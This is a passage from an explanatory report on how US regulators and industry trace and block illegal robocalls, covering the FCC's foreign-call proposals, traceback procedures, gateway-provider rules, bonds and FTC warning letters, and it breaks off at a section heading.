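A border rule would also miss many of the foreign callers who target Americans. NANC reports that almost 56% of the suspected illegal robocalls that the Industry Traceback Group traced between October 2021 and February 2022 came from callers abroad. Yet almost 60% of the traced calls started with a phone company based in the United States, at least on paper. If both figures are right, at least 15% of the traced calls came from foreign callers who used American phone companies. That is more than a quarter of the traced calls from abroad,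 and the true share could be much higher.

These calls never pass through a gateway provider, because they join the phone network inside the country. If the United States began blocking at the border, more callers would probably take this route, much as callers to Britain switched from landline to mobile numbers. But they would then depend on an American company that the FCC can regulate.

### American proposals to mark or restrict foreign calls

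In October 2025 the FCC moved closer to the other countries' approach. Its proposals, published in the Federal Register, would require gateway providers to mark every call from abroad. The companies that then carry the call would have to pass the mark on, and the last one would have to show the recipient that the call is foreign. Companies that use software to decide which calls to block would have to take a call's foreign origin into account.

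The FCC also asked for views on two stricter ideas:

- It could create a special area code for calls from abroad. Gateway providers might then have to block foreign calls that show any other American number.
- It could ban callers abroad from displaying an American number that isn't the one they are calling from, even if they have permission to use it.

In *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), a draft of the proposals the FCC voted on that May, the agency again asked whether it should do more about foreign calls.

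Marking calls as foreign would be the mildest of these measures, since the calls would still get through. It would also warn people when a call with a familiar area code came from abroad. A C-level signature doesn't do this, because most recipients never see it. But the mark would be the same for a fraudster and a bank's overseas call centre, and if Americans are as wary of foreign calls as British people say they themselves are, many would stop answering both.

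The two stricter ideas would burden legitimate callers more. A company that serves American customers from the Philippines could no longer display the number those customers know and can call back. The FCC asked whether a ban would persuade such companies to bring jobs back to the United States, which suggests it doesn't see the burden purely as a drawback. It also asked how a ban would affect Canada and the other countries that share the American numbering system.

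Travellers are a separate problem because their calls home also come from abroad and show a domestic number. The FCC asked whether phone companies can distinguish calls from roaming American mobiles from other foreign calls, and whether to exempt them. Finland and Ireland have shown that phone companies can identify roaming mobiles. But when an American uses an internet phone service from a hotel abroad, there may be no mobile operator that can confirm their location.

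In Britain, blocking foreign calls that show a domestic landline number seems to have stopped few legitimate calls. BT told Ofcom that it had received very few complaints about calls blocked by mistake, although people whose calls fail may not know whom to complain to. The FCC doesn't yet have the figures to make a similar judgment for the United States. In the same proposals, it asked how many calls come from abroad each year, how many of them show a false American number, and how many of those are illegal.

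## Tracing calls back to their source

Illegal calls that get past signing and blocking still leave billing records, which investigators can follow towards the caller in a traceback. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company on the call's path, and tracing a single call could take months.

The phone industry began tracing calls voluntarily. The TRACED Act of 2019 then required the FCC to register a single consortium to trace them. The Industry Traceback Group (ITG), led by the trade association USTelecom, has been the designated consortium since July 2020. Bercu (2025), who directs the ITG, told Congress that the Act "supercharged" work already under way.

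### From a complaint to a name

The ITG starts with evidence of a campaign, such as a voicemail or a honeypot recording. It needs the number that called, the number that received the call, and the date and time. The FCC describes the steps that follow:

1. The ITG enters the call in an online portal and notifies the terminating provider, whose customer received it.
2. The terminating provider finds the call in its records and enters the name of the company that handed it over.
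3. The ITG asks that company the same question, and continues backwards along the path.
4. The originating provider, if the ITG reaches it, identifies the customer who placed the call.

From May 2021, phone companies had to answer requests to trace calls "in a timely manner". In 2023, the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* set a 24-hour deadline for all domestic providers, effective January 2024.

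A traceback can end with a caller, a foreign provider or a company that doesn't answer. If it reaches a caller, the originating provider often acts without waiting for a regulator. In 2024 providers warned or disconnected the caller in 69% of completed tracebacks, down from 84% in 2023. In about 7% of completed tracebacks, the provider said someone had broken into its customer's system or account to make the calls.

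### An example with five phone companies

Suppose five companies carried a recorded call about a fake refund. The ITG opens a traceback at 10 a.m. on a Monday, and each American company uses its full 24 hours.

| Company | Role | Request arrives | Answer due | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Terminating provider | Monday | Tuesday | B handed over the call |
| B | Intermediate provider | Tuesday | Wednesday | C handed over the call |
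| C | Intermediate provider | Wednesday | Thursday | D handed over the call |
| D | Gateway provider | Thursday | Friday | E, a company abroad, handed over the call |
| E | Foreign originating provider | Friday | No deadline under the domestic rule | Perhaps the caller's name, perhaps nothing |

After four days the ITG has the name of a foreign company, E. The 24-hour rule covers only domestic providers, so the duty to answer stops at D. E may still have promised to answer, because foreign companies that send calls with American numbers directly to US providers must be listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD), an FCC register. Companies that file in the RMD promise to answer tracebacks within 24 hours. The FCC can remove a company from the register for breaking this promise, but it can't make E open its records.

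Quick answers can make tracing much faster. The Industry Traceback Group's *Identify the source. Cut off the call*, a web page for a 2026 workshop in Jakarta, quotes the FCC on a case that the group traced in under 24 hours, when it would once have taken at least four subpoenas and two to three months.

The trace can also fail before it reaches the border. If C ignores the request, the ITG never learns about D or E. Companies increasingly claim that they can't find the call in their records, according to the Industry Traceback Group (2025). Others pose as a real phone company, sometimes by registering a similar web address, so the company that accepted the call from them names the wrong business. The ITG now holds a provider responsible if the company it names is an impostor or refuses to cooperate. In the example, C would be responsible for the call if D had used a false identity.

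### How many calls the ITG traces

In 2024 the ITG traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls, slightly fewer than the 3,737 in 2023. It also traced 1,408 live scam calls, more than twice as many as the year before, for a total of 5,014. The average path had 4.9 hops, so the example above is fairly typical.

These tracebacks identified 714 phone companies. Of these, 77 (about 11%) failed to respond to three or more requests, compared with about 13% in 2023. The count leaves out companies that ignored only one or two requests, and it doesn't show what share of all requests went unanswered.

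The ITG has probably been opening tracebacks faster since then. Its Jakarta page gives a running total of about 40,000. The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) cites traceback number 22,774 for a call made in late January 2025. If the ITG numbers its tracebacks in order and the total counts them the same way, it has since opened about 17,000 more, or at least 800 a month, compared with about 420 a month in 2024.

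### Why few traces now end abroad

In 2020, about half of tracebacks ended at a foreign origin. In 2025, fewer than 10% did, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. This seems to contradict the FTC's view that perhaps most illegal robocalls start overseas.

Both can be right, because the ITG's figure depends on where phone companies say they are. The ITG found an average of 30 or more new providers each month in 2025. Most had given US locations in their filings, and some of the filings in the register used stolen identities. Calls through American front companies would therefore count as domestic.

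Callers abroad can also use equipment in the country they are calling. A SIM box holds many SIM cards and makes internet calls look like ordinary mobile calls. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026) describes a shift from foreign internet phone companies to SIM boxes in the United States, and reports that fraudsters also seem to be hacking businesses' internal phone systems to place calls.

The results also depend on which calls the ITG chooses to trace. In 2024 it traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes because it had decided to look for them, and it warns that this number doesn't indicate the share of scam calls that go through SIM boxes. The fall from 50% to under 10% is good evidence that fewer of the calls it traces enter openly from abroad, but not that foreign scammers have given up.

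The change could still help enforcement, because SIM boxes cost more to use than ordinary internet calling and, like SIM farms, usually need equipment in the country, where police can find it. Rupy, a lawyer who helped develop the ITG and helps clients fight illegal robocalls, says the ITG and large mobile companies have already reduced illegal SIM box calls by working together.

### Tracing a few hundred calls out of billions

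Prasad and colleagues reported only a few hundred tracebacks a month, compared with more than four billion robocalls. But because robocallers play the same recording to huge numbers of people, one traced call can identify the phone company behind many others.

For example, in early 2025, recorded calls claiming to be from "Mary" or "Kimberly" at Walmart told people that their account had a $919.45 order for a PlayStation 5, and asked them to press 1 to cancel it. Some people who pressed 1 reached a person who tried to get their Social Security number. According to the FCC, YouMail estimated that the campaign made nearly 8 million calls. The ITG traced 29 of them, or about one in 275,000. The FCC identified SK Teleco as the originating provider for 13 of the traced calls, which was enough for it to order the company to investigate and block the traffic.

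Small campaigns are the most likely to escape tracing. If the ITG picked 300 illegal calls at random each month, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one call from a campaign that made up 1% of the total. For a campaign that made up 0.01%, the chance would be about 3%. With two billion illegal calls a month, that smaller campaign would still make 200,000 calls. The ITG does better than random selection by choosing campaigns that look large or harmful.

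Prasad and colleagues found some evidence that this works when they studied Project Point of No Entry, an FTC programme that uses tracebacks to warn phone companies about illegal traffic. Its 1,353 tracebacks covered campaigns that made 5.5% of the honeypot calls the researchers had grouped into campaigns.

But one traceback may reveal only one of a campaign's routes. The campaigns that appeared in both sets of data used an average of 1.6 phone companies to get their calls into the network. The most persistent campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten.

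Sampling is also much less useful against small, targeted frauds. *Jäger* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fake kidnapping in which the caller imitates the voice of a victim's relative. There may be no large campaign to sample, so investigators have to trace the particular call. Even in large campaigns, AI agents could word every call differently, leaving investigators no common recording to match.

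### Campaigns that ran for a year before anyone traced them

The honeypot recorded 101 of the campaigns in the FTC project's data. For 96 of them, it received a call an average of 387 days before the first call that investigators traced. This average excludes the five campaigns that the honeypot recorded later, so the average delay across all 101 would be somewhat shorter.

Tracing causes little of this delay, since it takes hours or days. Most of the 387 days passed before the earliest traced call in the data was made. Investigators may not have noticed the campaign, or may have considered others more urgent. A honeypot could flag new recordings early, but someone would still have to decide which to pursue.

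A year is especially long given that more than half of the callback numbers in the honeypot recordings lasted less than a day. In the example with five companies, such a number would be out of use before B had answered. The traceback could still continue, because it relies on billing records. But investigators who wanted to call the scammers back, or to ask another company to shut down the callback number, would usually be too late.

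### How a refusal to answer became evidence

A company that helped robocallers used to have good reason to ignore a traceback request, since answering might expose its customer and not answering ended the trace. Companies now promise to answer these requests when they register in the RMD, so ignoring one can make a company's registration deficient. In September 2025 the FCC (2025) told a group of companies that their registrations were deficient because they had failed to answer one or more traceback requests.

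The FCC can prove that a company didn't answer a traceback request much more easily than it can prove fraud. It needs only the ITG's records of what the group asked and when, while it may need a recording and evidence that the recipient never consented to show that a call was illegal.

The SK Teleco case tested the approach. The company had certified under penalty of perjury that it would answer within 24 hours, but between 31 March and 11 April 2025 it failed to respond to 16 requests about the Walmart calls. The case then proceeded as follows:

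- On 2 December 2025 the FCC notified SK Teleco of suspected illegal traffic and told it to answer the 16 requests within 14 days.
- On 3 and 10 December SK Teleco replied. It said that its email system had classified the requests as spam and that it had completed its answers or was completing them. The ITG later confirmed that it had not received them.
- On 20 April 2026 the FCC gave the company another 14 days to explain itself. Someone signed for the letter, but SK Teleco didn't reply.
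- On 12 June 2026 the FCC ordered other phone companies to stop accepting its calls and removed it from the RMD.

The ITG calls this the first shutdown driven by the 24-hour rule. A spam filter could plausibly explain the first missed requests, but not the company's failure to answer them after the FCC had pointed them out. The shutdown still took more than 14 months from the first unanswered request to the final order, far longer than most robocallers need to find another phone company.

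Sometimes tracing a call changes a company's behaviour much sooner. The gateway provider Voxbeam blocked all traffic from a foreign company, Axfone, within 24 hours of receiving the first of four traceback requests, according to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider*. The next section discusses why the FCC proposed a fine anyway.

### Automating the search

In principle, a STIR/SHAKEN signature lets investigators skip several steps, because it names the company that signed the call. In 2024 the ITG found a signing provider on the path in 70% of tracebacks, but the signer matched the originating provider in only 55%. Adei and colleagues add that a dishonest company can sign a call but include a link to its public key that never loads, so nobody can check the signature.

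The ITG could also ask phone companies to answer its requests automatically. But the requests would still have to go out one at a time, and a single company that lied or had a broken system could stop the trace. A central database of all call records would be faster, but it would reveal who phones whom and which phone companies do business together. Adei and colleagues designed Jäger, a system for automated tracing, to get the speed of a central database without exposing its contents.

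Each phone company would send an encrypted record of every call, naming itself, the company before it and the company after it. Two separate bodies would run the system. A record store would hold the encrypted records, and a traceback authority would decide who may open them. It works roughly like this:

1. A phone company combines the caller's number, the recipient's number and the time of the call, and asks the authority to help turn them into a label. The authority applies a secret key, but the method (an oblivious pseudorandom function) hides the call details from it.
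2. The company encrypts its record so that only someone with the label and the authority's signature on it can open it.
3. It sends the record to the store with a group signature, which proves that a member company sent it without revealing which one.
4. To trace a call, a company that knows the two numbers and the time recreates the label. It gets the authority's permission, retrieves the matching records and puts the path together.

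If the records contradict each other, the authority can find out who submitted a false one. Limits on the number of requests make it harder to search for calls by guessing numbers and times. The privacy guarantees assume that the authority and the store don't work together against the phone companies. A dishonest authority could also refuse to identify a company that sent false records.

Because each record names the neighbouring companies, Jäger can work without every company taking part. In the earlier example, a record from D alone would show that the call came from E. The ITG could learn this within seconds instead of waiting until Friday. But E's customer would still be unknown, because the records contain only phone companies' names. Automation speeds up the trace to the border, but it doesn't require companies abroad to answer.

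Adei and colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated network of 7,000 phone companies handling 10,000 calls a second, or more than 800 million a day. They chose the call rate because they found no reliable count of American calls, and they generated artificial records because the law protects real ones. They report that a trace takes a few seconds. At that volume, the record store would need about 257 virtual processors, roughly eight times as many as their test machine had, and the phone companies together would need about 208. The processing power needed grows in proportion to the number of calls, so small companies would need little equipment.

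Such a system could also shorten the 387-day delay, because investigators could trace many more of the calls that reach a honeypot instead of picking a few. The investigators would then need enough staff to act on the results. Phone companies that profit from robocalls would be unlikely to join voluntarily, and Adei and colleagues accept that regulators would have to require participation.

### Tracing calls in other countries

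The other way to get past company D is to have someone in E's country ask the same question. The ITG is promoting this idea in the 11-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In January 2026, ASEAN endorsed a guide to anti-scam policies that recommends a regional traceback system.

Under the ITG's proposal, all 11 countries would use one portal, which could connect to the American one. A cross-border request would include the two phone numbers, the date and time of the call, and the company that handed it over. Customer files and billing records would stay in the country where they are held, and investigators would have to obtain the caller's identity under that country's law. This should make the plan easier for governments to accept, but a successful trace could end with only the name of a foreign phone company if local authorities decline to identify its customer.

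The ITG advises countries to first choose a body to run tracebacks, then give phone companies a legal basis for sharing the data. It says governments most often miss the second step. In the United States, a bill in Congress called the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act would strengthen the existing legal basis by protecting companies from lawsuits over receiving, sharing or publishing traceback information. It would also let the FCC choose its traceback consortium every three years instead of every year.

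The ASEAN system is still a plan, and its value would depend on cooperation from the countries where scammers operate. Myanmar and Cambodia are members, but their authorities have struggled to control scam compounds or have tolerated them. India, the source of most of the Social Security calls in the Arizona case, is outside ASEAN, so American investigators would need a separate arrangement to trace calls there.

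## Making gateway providers answer for foreign calls

When investigators trace a foreign call, they often identify both a foreign phone company and the American gateway provider that accepted the call from it. US authorities can rarely punish the foreign company, so since 2020 they have put more responsibility on the gateway provider.

### The theory of gatekeeper liability

This strategy is usually called gatekeeper liability, a name from Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). The liability falls on private parties who did not plan the wrongdoing and are not its main beneficiaries, but who can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples.

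Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, says that the success of gatekeeper liability depends partly on the gatekeeper's money and expertise. When the wrongdoing is deliberate, it also depends heavily on how easily wrongdoers can find someone else to deal with. For robocalls, this means a gateway provider must be able to recognise illegal traffic cheaply, and callers must not be able to switch providers easily.

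Gateway providers do well on the first condition because they can see very short calls, sudden bursts of calls and numbers dialled in sequence, even though they can't hear the calls. The second condition is doubtful in a network of over 1,000 phone companies.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is hard to justify, because its supporters have to show that adding it to existing penalties deters wrongdoing more efficiently than punishing the individuals and firms responsible. This objection is weaker for offshore robocalls, because authorities so rarely punish the callers directly. But a gateway provider that fears liability may still turn away a bank's overseas call centre along with the fraudsters.

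### When a provider has a reason to refuse

A gateway provider that cares only about money will refuse a customer's calls if

*p × L > R*

Here *R* is the monthly profit from the calls, *p* is the monthly chance that the authorities penalise the provider for carrying them, and *L* is what the provider would then lose. *L* can be much smaller than the official fine, because a company can't lose more than it has.

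In these invented examples, the calls bring in a profit of $10,000 a month and the fine is $1 million:

| Gateway provider | What it could lose | Refusing pays if the monthly chance of a penalty is above |
|---|---|---|
| Large company that can pay the fine | $1,000,000 | 1% |
| Small company with $100,000 and no legitimate business | $100,000 | 10% |
| The same small company after posting a $100,000 bond | $200,000 | 5% |
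| Small company with $100,000 and a legitimate business worth $700,000, if the authorities can also shut it down | $800,000 | 1.25% |

A fine that worries a large company may have little effect on a small one. Being shut down is a serious threat to a company with legitimate customers, but a company that mostly carries illegal calls loses little more than the cost of starting again under another name.

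Slow enforcement also helps the provider. When the university honeypot recorded a campaign before investigators traced it, the gap averaged 387 days. A provider earning $10,000 a month would make about $127,000 in that time, and its owners could take the money out of the company before any fine.

The calculation assumes that the provider knows which calls are illegal. If the law punishes only providers that know, some will avoid finding out. Kraakman describes a related problem identified by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen: a firm that monitors its employees more closely may also produce evidence against itself. One solution is to penalise firms that fail to take reasonable steps to find out. The FCC took roughly this approach in 2022, but the first major cases against gateway providers relied on proving fraud.

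### The federal cases of 2020

In January 2020 the Justice Department sued two groups of gateway companies, the Palumbos' in Arizona and Jon Kahen's in New York. It sued under the Anti-Fraud Injunction Act, which lets the government ask a civil court to stop a continuing fraud. In March a judge ordered the Palumbos to stop carrying calls while the case continued, and a permanent ban followed later that year.

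This was much faster than the FCC's attempt to fine Scott Rhodes, which took more than five years to reach a judgment. An injunction also works against a company with no money. But the government had to build a fraud case against each company, and a merely careless provider would have been much harder to pursue.

It is impossible to tell how much the two cases reduced robocalls, because the pandemic closed call centres soon after the lawsuits began.

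### The evidence behind the 2022 rules

The FCC adopted rules specifically for gateway providers in May 2022, relying mainly on tracebacks. According to the order in the Federal Register, the Industry Traceback Group's 2021 report identified 347 providers responsible for transmitting illegal robocalls. Of these, 111 were gateway providers and 115 were foreign companies where the calls originated, together making up 65% of the total.

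This percentage is a share of companies, so a gateway provider that carried one traced call counts as much as one that carried hundreds. It doesn't show that 65% of illegal robocalls came from abroad, but it does show that the problem involved far more gateway providers than the Justice Department could sue one at a time.

The FCC also cited figures on companies that ignored traceback requests. The worst 10% accounted for 48% of the unanswered requests, and more than two-thirds of that 10% were foreign. If foreign companies often don't answer, the gateway provider is the last company on the path that investigators can count on to answer, or at least punish for not answering.

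### Which calls the rules cover

The FCC classifies companies call by call. A large phone company can be the gateway provider for a call it receives directly from a foreign company and passes on, and the terminating provider for the next call.

The FCC first proposed to cover only calls that start abroad. It dropped this condition because a gateway provider often doesn't know where a call started, although it always knows which company handed it over. As a result, the rules also cover a call that starts in Florida and passes through a foreign company on its way to Texas. This closes a loophole for American robocallers who send calls abroad and back to hide their source.

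The duties apply only to calls that show an American number. ZipDX, a conference-calling company, warned that robocallers would switch to foreign numbers. The FCC replied that illegal calls from abroad succeed because people think they come from American callers. Experience in Europe since then supports both sides. Some callers to Ireland switched to British numbers, but people in Britain say they are much less likely to answer an unfamiliar foreign number than a domestic one.

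Some companies wanted the FCC to regulate "conversational" traffic differently from the very short calls typical of robocalls. The FCC refused because robocallers would learn from any fixed limit how long they had to keep people on the line.

### Signing, answering and blocking

Gateway providers' first duty was to start signing unsigned calls by 30 June 2023, usually with a C attestation. The FCC admitted that some of the expected benefits rested on "reasoned predictions arising from disputed record evidence".

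The second was to answer traceback requests within 24 hours, a deadline that the FCC later extended to all domestic providers. A gateway provider has to name only the company that handed it the call. Weekends and federal holidays don't count toward the 24 hours, so a request that arrives at 3 p.m. on a Friday is normally due by 3 p.m. on Monday. The Industry Traceback Group had reported that the average step in a traceback already took less than a day, and that many providers answered within 30 minutes. The deadline therefore mattered most for slow or unwilling companies. The FCC was also worried that foreign companies might no longer have their records by the time investigators reached them.

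Third, a gateway provider must block illegal traffic after the FCC notifies it. The notice must describe the suspicious calls and explain why the FCC thinks they are illegal. The provider then gets at least 14 days to investigate, and must start blocking within the period the notice sets unless it finds that the calls are legal. If it refuses, the FCC can order other companies to stop accepting its traffic, a power the next section covers.

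The provider must also keep blocking calls that are "substantially similar" to the ones in the notice. The FCC deliberately left this phrase vague, because if the duty covered only particular phone numbers, or only the foreign company that sent the calls, robocallers could avoid it by changing either. The provider has to submit a plan for recognising similar calls, and the FCC suggests looking at how long calls last, how many connect and whether they imitate local numbers. A provider that blocks some lawful calls by mistake while following its approved plan is safe from penalties under FCC rules, but one that blocks too little has no such protection.

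Gateway providers must use a reasonable "do not originate" list to block, without waiting for a notice, calls from numbers that should never make calls, such as a government helpline that only receives them. The FCC decided not to require providers to block calls based on suspicious patterns alone. It feared that defining those patterns precisely would help robocallers avoid detection, and it thought callers whose lawful calls were blocked would need a reliable way to complain.

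### Knowing the upstream provider

The fourth duty comes closest to Kraakman's theory. A gateway provider must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the foreign company that passes calls directly to it isn't using it to send a high volume of illegal calls into the United States.

The FCC first proposed that gateway providers check whether the caller had the right to use the American number. It dropped this idea because a gateway provider usually has no relationship with the caller, only with the foreign phone company whose calls it carries and bills for. The FCC wrote that it would ideally put the duty on the originating provider, but would face "substantial difficulties" enforcing this abroad.

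The rule lets a gateway provider choose its own steps, such as investigating the foreign company's practices, monitoring its traffic or insisting on a contract that allows the provider to cut the company off. The provider must describe its approach in its filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's register of phone companies. If it repeatedly lets in a high volume of illegal calls, the FCC considers its steps ineffective, even if they looked thorough in the filing.

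But "high volume" depends partly on what share of the provider's foreign traffic is illegal. This makes sense for a company that occasionally misses a scam. It is more lenient toward very large providers, since 1% of a billion calls is 10 million.

The duty also covers only the company that passes calls directly to the gateway provider. If a call centre in one country uses a phone company in a second, which passes the calls to a wholesaler in a third, the American gateway provider has to know only the wholesaler. It can require the wholesaler by contract to check its own customers, but the FCC does not make it do so.

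Gateway providers also have a general duty to take reasonable steps against illegal robocalls, and they can't accept calls with American numbers directly from a foreign company that isn't in the register. Voxbeam apparently accepted such calls from the foreign company Axfone while Axfone was not in the register. Voxbeam blocked Axfone quickly after a traceback, but the FCC still proposed a $4.5 million fine for the calls it had already accepted.

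The FCC expected the country to gain $13.5 billion a year from ending illegal robocalls, and it predicted that the 2022 rules would achieve "a large share" of that gain. USTelecom, the trade association that leads the Industry Traceback Group, objected that this reasoning would justify almost any rule that cost less than $13.5 billion. The FCC denied this, but it did not estimate how many calls each duty would prevent.

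### Making providers post a bond

None of these duties solves the problem of the small company with nothing to lose. Two bills in Congress, both called the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, could make phone companies put up money in advance. The House version would let the FCC require a bond of up to $100,000 before a provider could file in the register, if the FCC found this necessary. The Senate version would require a $100,000 bond. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of May 2026, Congress had held no hearings specifically about robocalls since the start of 2025. Both bills will lapse if they have not become law by the time the new Congress begins in January 2027.

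A company would normally buy the bond from an insurer, which would have to pay if the company let illegal calls through. The insurer would therefore have a reason to investigate the company first. This may be the bond's main advantage, because a private insurer can refuse a suspicious customer without proving anything in court. Supporters also think that changing providers' incentives may work better than trying to keep ahead of scammers technologically.

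A $100,000 bond is small compared with the possible harm, though. At the median reported loss to phone fraud of $1,835, it would compensate about 54 victims. With the bond, deterring the small company in the invented example above still takes more than a 5% chance of a penalty each month, half the chance needed without it.

A flat bond also requires the same amount from a rural phone company as from a wholesaler that carries hundreds of millions of calls. The Congressional Research Service warns that the cost could burden small providers or take money from the network upgrades they need to sign calls. A bond that grew with the number of foreign calls would fit the risk better. If foreign companies in the register had to post one too, American authorities could reach some of their money.

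### Warning letters to gateway providers

The FTC has tried a cheaper approach called Project Point of No Entry. It uses tracebacks to identify gateway providers that are letting in illegal calls, writes to demand that they stop and warn them that they may be violating the Telemarketing Sales Rule, and then monitors them. It can investigate or sue those that continue.

The first 24 companies received their letters between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Commsrisk's *FTC ‘Ramps Up Fight’ on Illegal Robocalls by Publicly Naming 24 Telcos*. They included the established carriers Inteliquent and iBasis. Seven more companies received letters in November 2023, and the FCC wrote to the same seven separately. The FCC's announcement lists CenturyLink, Tata Communications (America) and Bandwidth among them. Companies like these have valuable legitimate businesses, so the theory predicts that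 they will respond to a warning.

The FTC reported that 22 of the first 24 companies had stopped or significantly reduced the illegal robocalls on their networks. Tracebacks involving the 24 companies fell about 71%, from 1,043 in one year to 306 in the next.

This is good evidence that the named companies changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that Americans received fewer illegal calls. The number of tracebacks depends on which calls the Industry Traceback Group chooses to trace. Even the FCC said only that a decrease "may be an indication of reduced illegal traffic", as The Record reported. The FTC had picked these companies because they appeared in many tracebacks, and companies picked after an unusually bad year tend to look better the next year anyway.

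The calls may have moved to other gateway providers. The seven companies in the second round were involved in 452 tracebacks. Adding these to the 306 gives 758, only 27% below the original 1,043. This comparison is rough, because the totals may cover different periods and the seven companies may have been carrying illegal calls all along. Counting tracebacks across all gateway providers in both years would show how much traffic moved.

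### Did 99% of the targeted campaigns stop?

Prasad and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to measure the project's results. They searched their two honeypots, the Robocall Observatory and RRAPTOR, for calls matching the 1,353 recordings attached to the 31 letters. They conclude that about 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped after the FTC acted, but don't show how they calculated this.

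The closest figures in the paper give the share of campaigns active in 2024 that matched one the FTC had targeted. That share was 0.5% at the Observatory (8 of 1,621 campaigns) and 0.6% at RRAPTOR (94 of 15,084), so more than 99% of the active campaigns were ones the FTC had not targeted. These figures don't show what share of the targeted campaigns had stopped. If the FTC had targeted only ten campaigns and eight had survived, those eight would still have made up 0.5% of the Observatory's campaigns.

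The correct denominator is the number of targeted campaigns, and the paper gives two possible counts. The Observatory had recorded 101 of the campaigns in the FTC's letters. If the eight campaigns that were still active each matched a different one of these 101, 8% were still active and 92% had stopped. But the matching calls in the Observatory fell into 1,925 smaller groups, which the researchers also call campaigns. Eight out of 1,925 is 0.4%, which would mean 99.6% had stopped.

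Counting calls avoids some of this confusion. Targeted campaigns made 5.5% of the Observatory calls that the researchers could group into campaigns (19,735 of 360,723), but only 0.6% in 2024 (53 of 9,548), a drop of about 90%. Their share was higher at RRAPTOR, at 1.4%, but RRAPTOR has no data from before 2024. The targeted campaigns clearly became much less common, even if the 99% figure is too precise.

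The 5.5% figure is a share of 360,723 calls, which are only those that had enough sound and resembled at least one other recording, out of more than 10 million that the Observatory received. Prasad and colleagues describe it in places as a share of all the robocalls or honeypot traffic in their study, but the share among the remaining calls is unknown. The figure could also be too low for the period covered by the FTC's letters, because the traced calls in those letters span less than three years and the 360,723 calls span more than five.

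### What would have happened without the letters

Many campaigns end without regulatory action, and the average callback number in the Observatory's recordings lasted only 88 days. But on average, a long time passed between the honeypot's first recording of a targeted campaign and the first traced call. The targeted campaigns were therefore probably more durable than most, so it is unlikely that nearly all of them were about to stop anyway.

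Some of these campaigns would have ended without a letter. If half of all such campaigns ended on their own each year (an invented rate), about two-thirds of those the FTC named in May 2022 would have disappeared by January 2024 anyway, compared with only about one in ten of those named in November 2023. The study doesn't compare these two groups or follow similar campaigns that no letter mentioned, so it can't show how many campaigns the letters ended.

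A campaign can also seem to stop when the people behind it record a new message, because the researchers define a campaign by its recording and match campaigns between honeypots by comparing transcripts. If scammers changed the item in a fake Amazon order from a phone to a laptop and reworded the rest, the researchers would count the old campaign as ended and the new recording as a separate campaign, even though victims would be no better off.

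Some callers also spread their calls over several phone companies. The campaign that threatened to cut off people's electricity used ten, and one that impersonated Amazon used five. If, for example, a letter has a 70% chance of closing any one route, sending letters to all ten companies has only about a 3% chance of closing every route, even if the callers find no replacements.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that the few campaigns that survived did so because they used several companies. This is plausible, but they don't report survival rates for campaigns with one route and campaigns with many. They found that most of the survivors impersonated Amazon, while the campaign with ten routes impersonated an electricity company.

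### The effect of the 2022 rules themselves

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the FCC's gateway rules. The FTC's results don't measure that effect, because its letters relied on a different rule. The two efforts are also hard to separate because they happened at about the same time. The FTC sent its first letters in the month that the FCC adopted its rules, and the rest of the first round overlapped with the FCC's deadlines, which ran from September 2022 to June 2023.

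The drop in honeypot calls by early 2024 is consistent with the rules working, but calls had been declining since well before the rules existed.

The duties apply only to foreign calls that show an American number, so researchers could compare these with foreign calls that show a foreign number, before and after each deadline. They would need to check whether callers had switched from one kind of number to the other. Gateway providers have the necessary records, but in 2025 the FCC was still asking how many calls come from abroad each year.

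The falling share of tracebacks that end abroad is more suggestive, since we would expect it if gateway providers had become more careful about whom they deal with. But the callers seem to have responded by using American front companies and SIM boxes, which let them avoid gateway providers altogether. Kraakman's theory gives reason to look for this kind of way around gateway providers.

The FCC is now trying to strengthen the equivalent duty for originating providers, which such callers have to use instead. These providers must already know their customers but can largely decide how. In April 2026, the FCC asked what information providers should have to collect before a customer can make calls, how they should verify it, and how to make penalties proportionate to the harm, according to the Congressional Research Service.

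## Cutting named callers and carriers off the network

A phone company that ignores the FCC still needs other American phone companies to carry its calls, so the FCC can cut it off by telling them to refuse its traffic. It can issue a blocking order against the traffic of particular callers or a particular phone company. It can also remove a phone company from the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD), where a company must be listed before others may accept its calls. The FCC has used blocking orders against a few large operations, and has disconnected more than a thousand companies in a single day by removing them from the RMD.

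### The car warranty calls

Millions of Americans have heard a recording that begins "We've been trying to reach you concerning your car's extended warranty". In its *Robocall Enforcement Notice to All U.S.-Based Voice Service Providers* (2022), the FCC blamed a group led by Roy Cox Jr. and Aaron Michael Jones, which did business under several names, including Sumco Panama, for more than eight billion illegal calls since at least 2018. More than five billion of the calls came in three months of 2021, according to the FCC (2023). They went to over 500 million phone numbers and displayed more than a million caller IDs.

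The authorities acted in July 2022:

- On 7 July the FCC wrote to eight phone companies that tracebacks had linked to the calls. They had to stop the traffic at once, report back within 48 hours and explain within 14 days how they would keep such callers out. The FCC also told all other American phone companies that they could block the eight without legal risk. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued the group the same day.
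- On 21 July the FCC ordered every American phone company to take immediate steps against the group's traffic. The eight companies had failed to respond to their letters as required, according to TLP's *FCC Order re* (2022), a law firm's note.

The difference between allowing and requiring phone companies to block calls matters because callers need only one route. If most companies had blocked the eight but a few had kept earning money from them, the calls could have continued through those few. Mintz's *Commission Takes Enforcement Action Against Robocallers* (2022) describes the order as the first of its kind.

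### A fall of 80% or 99%

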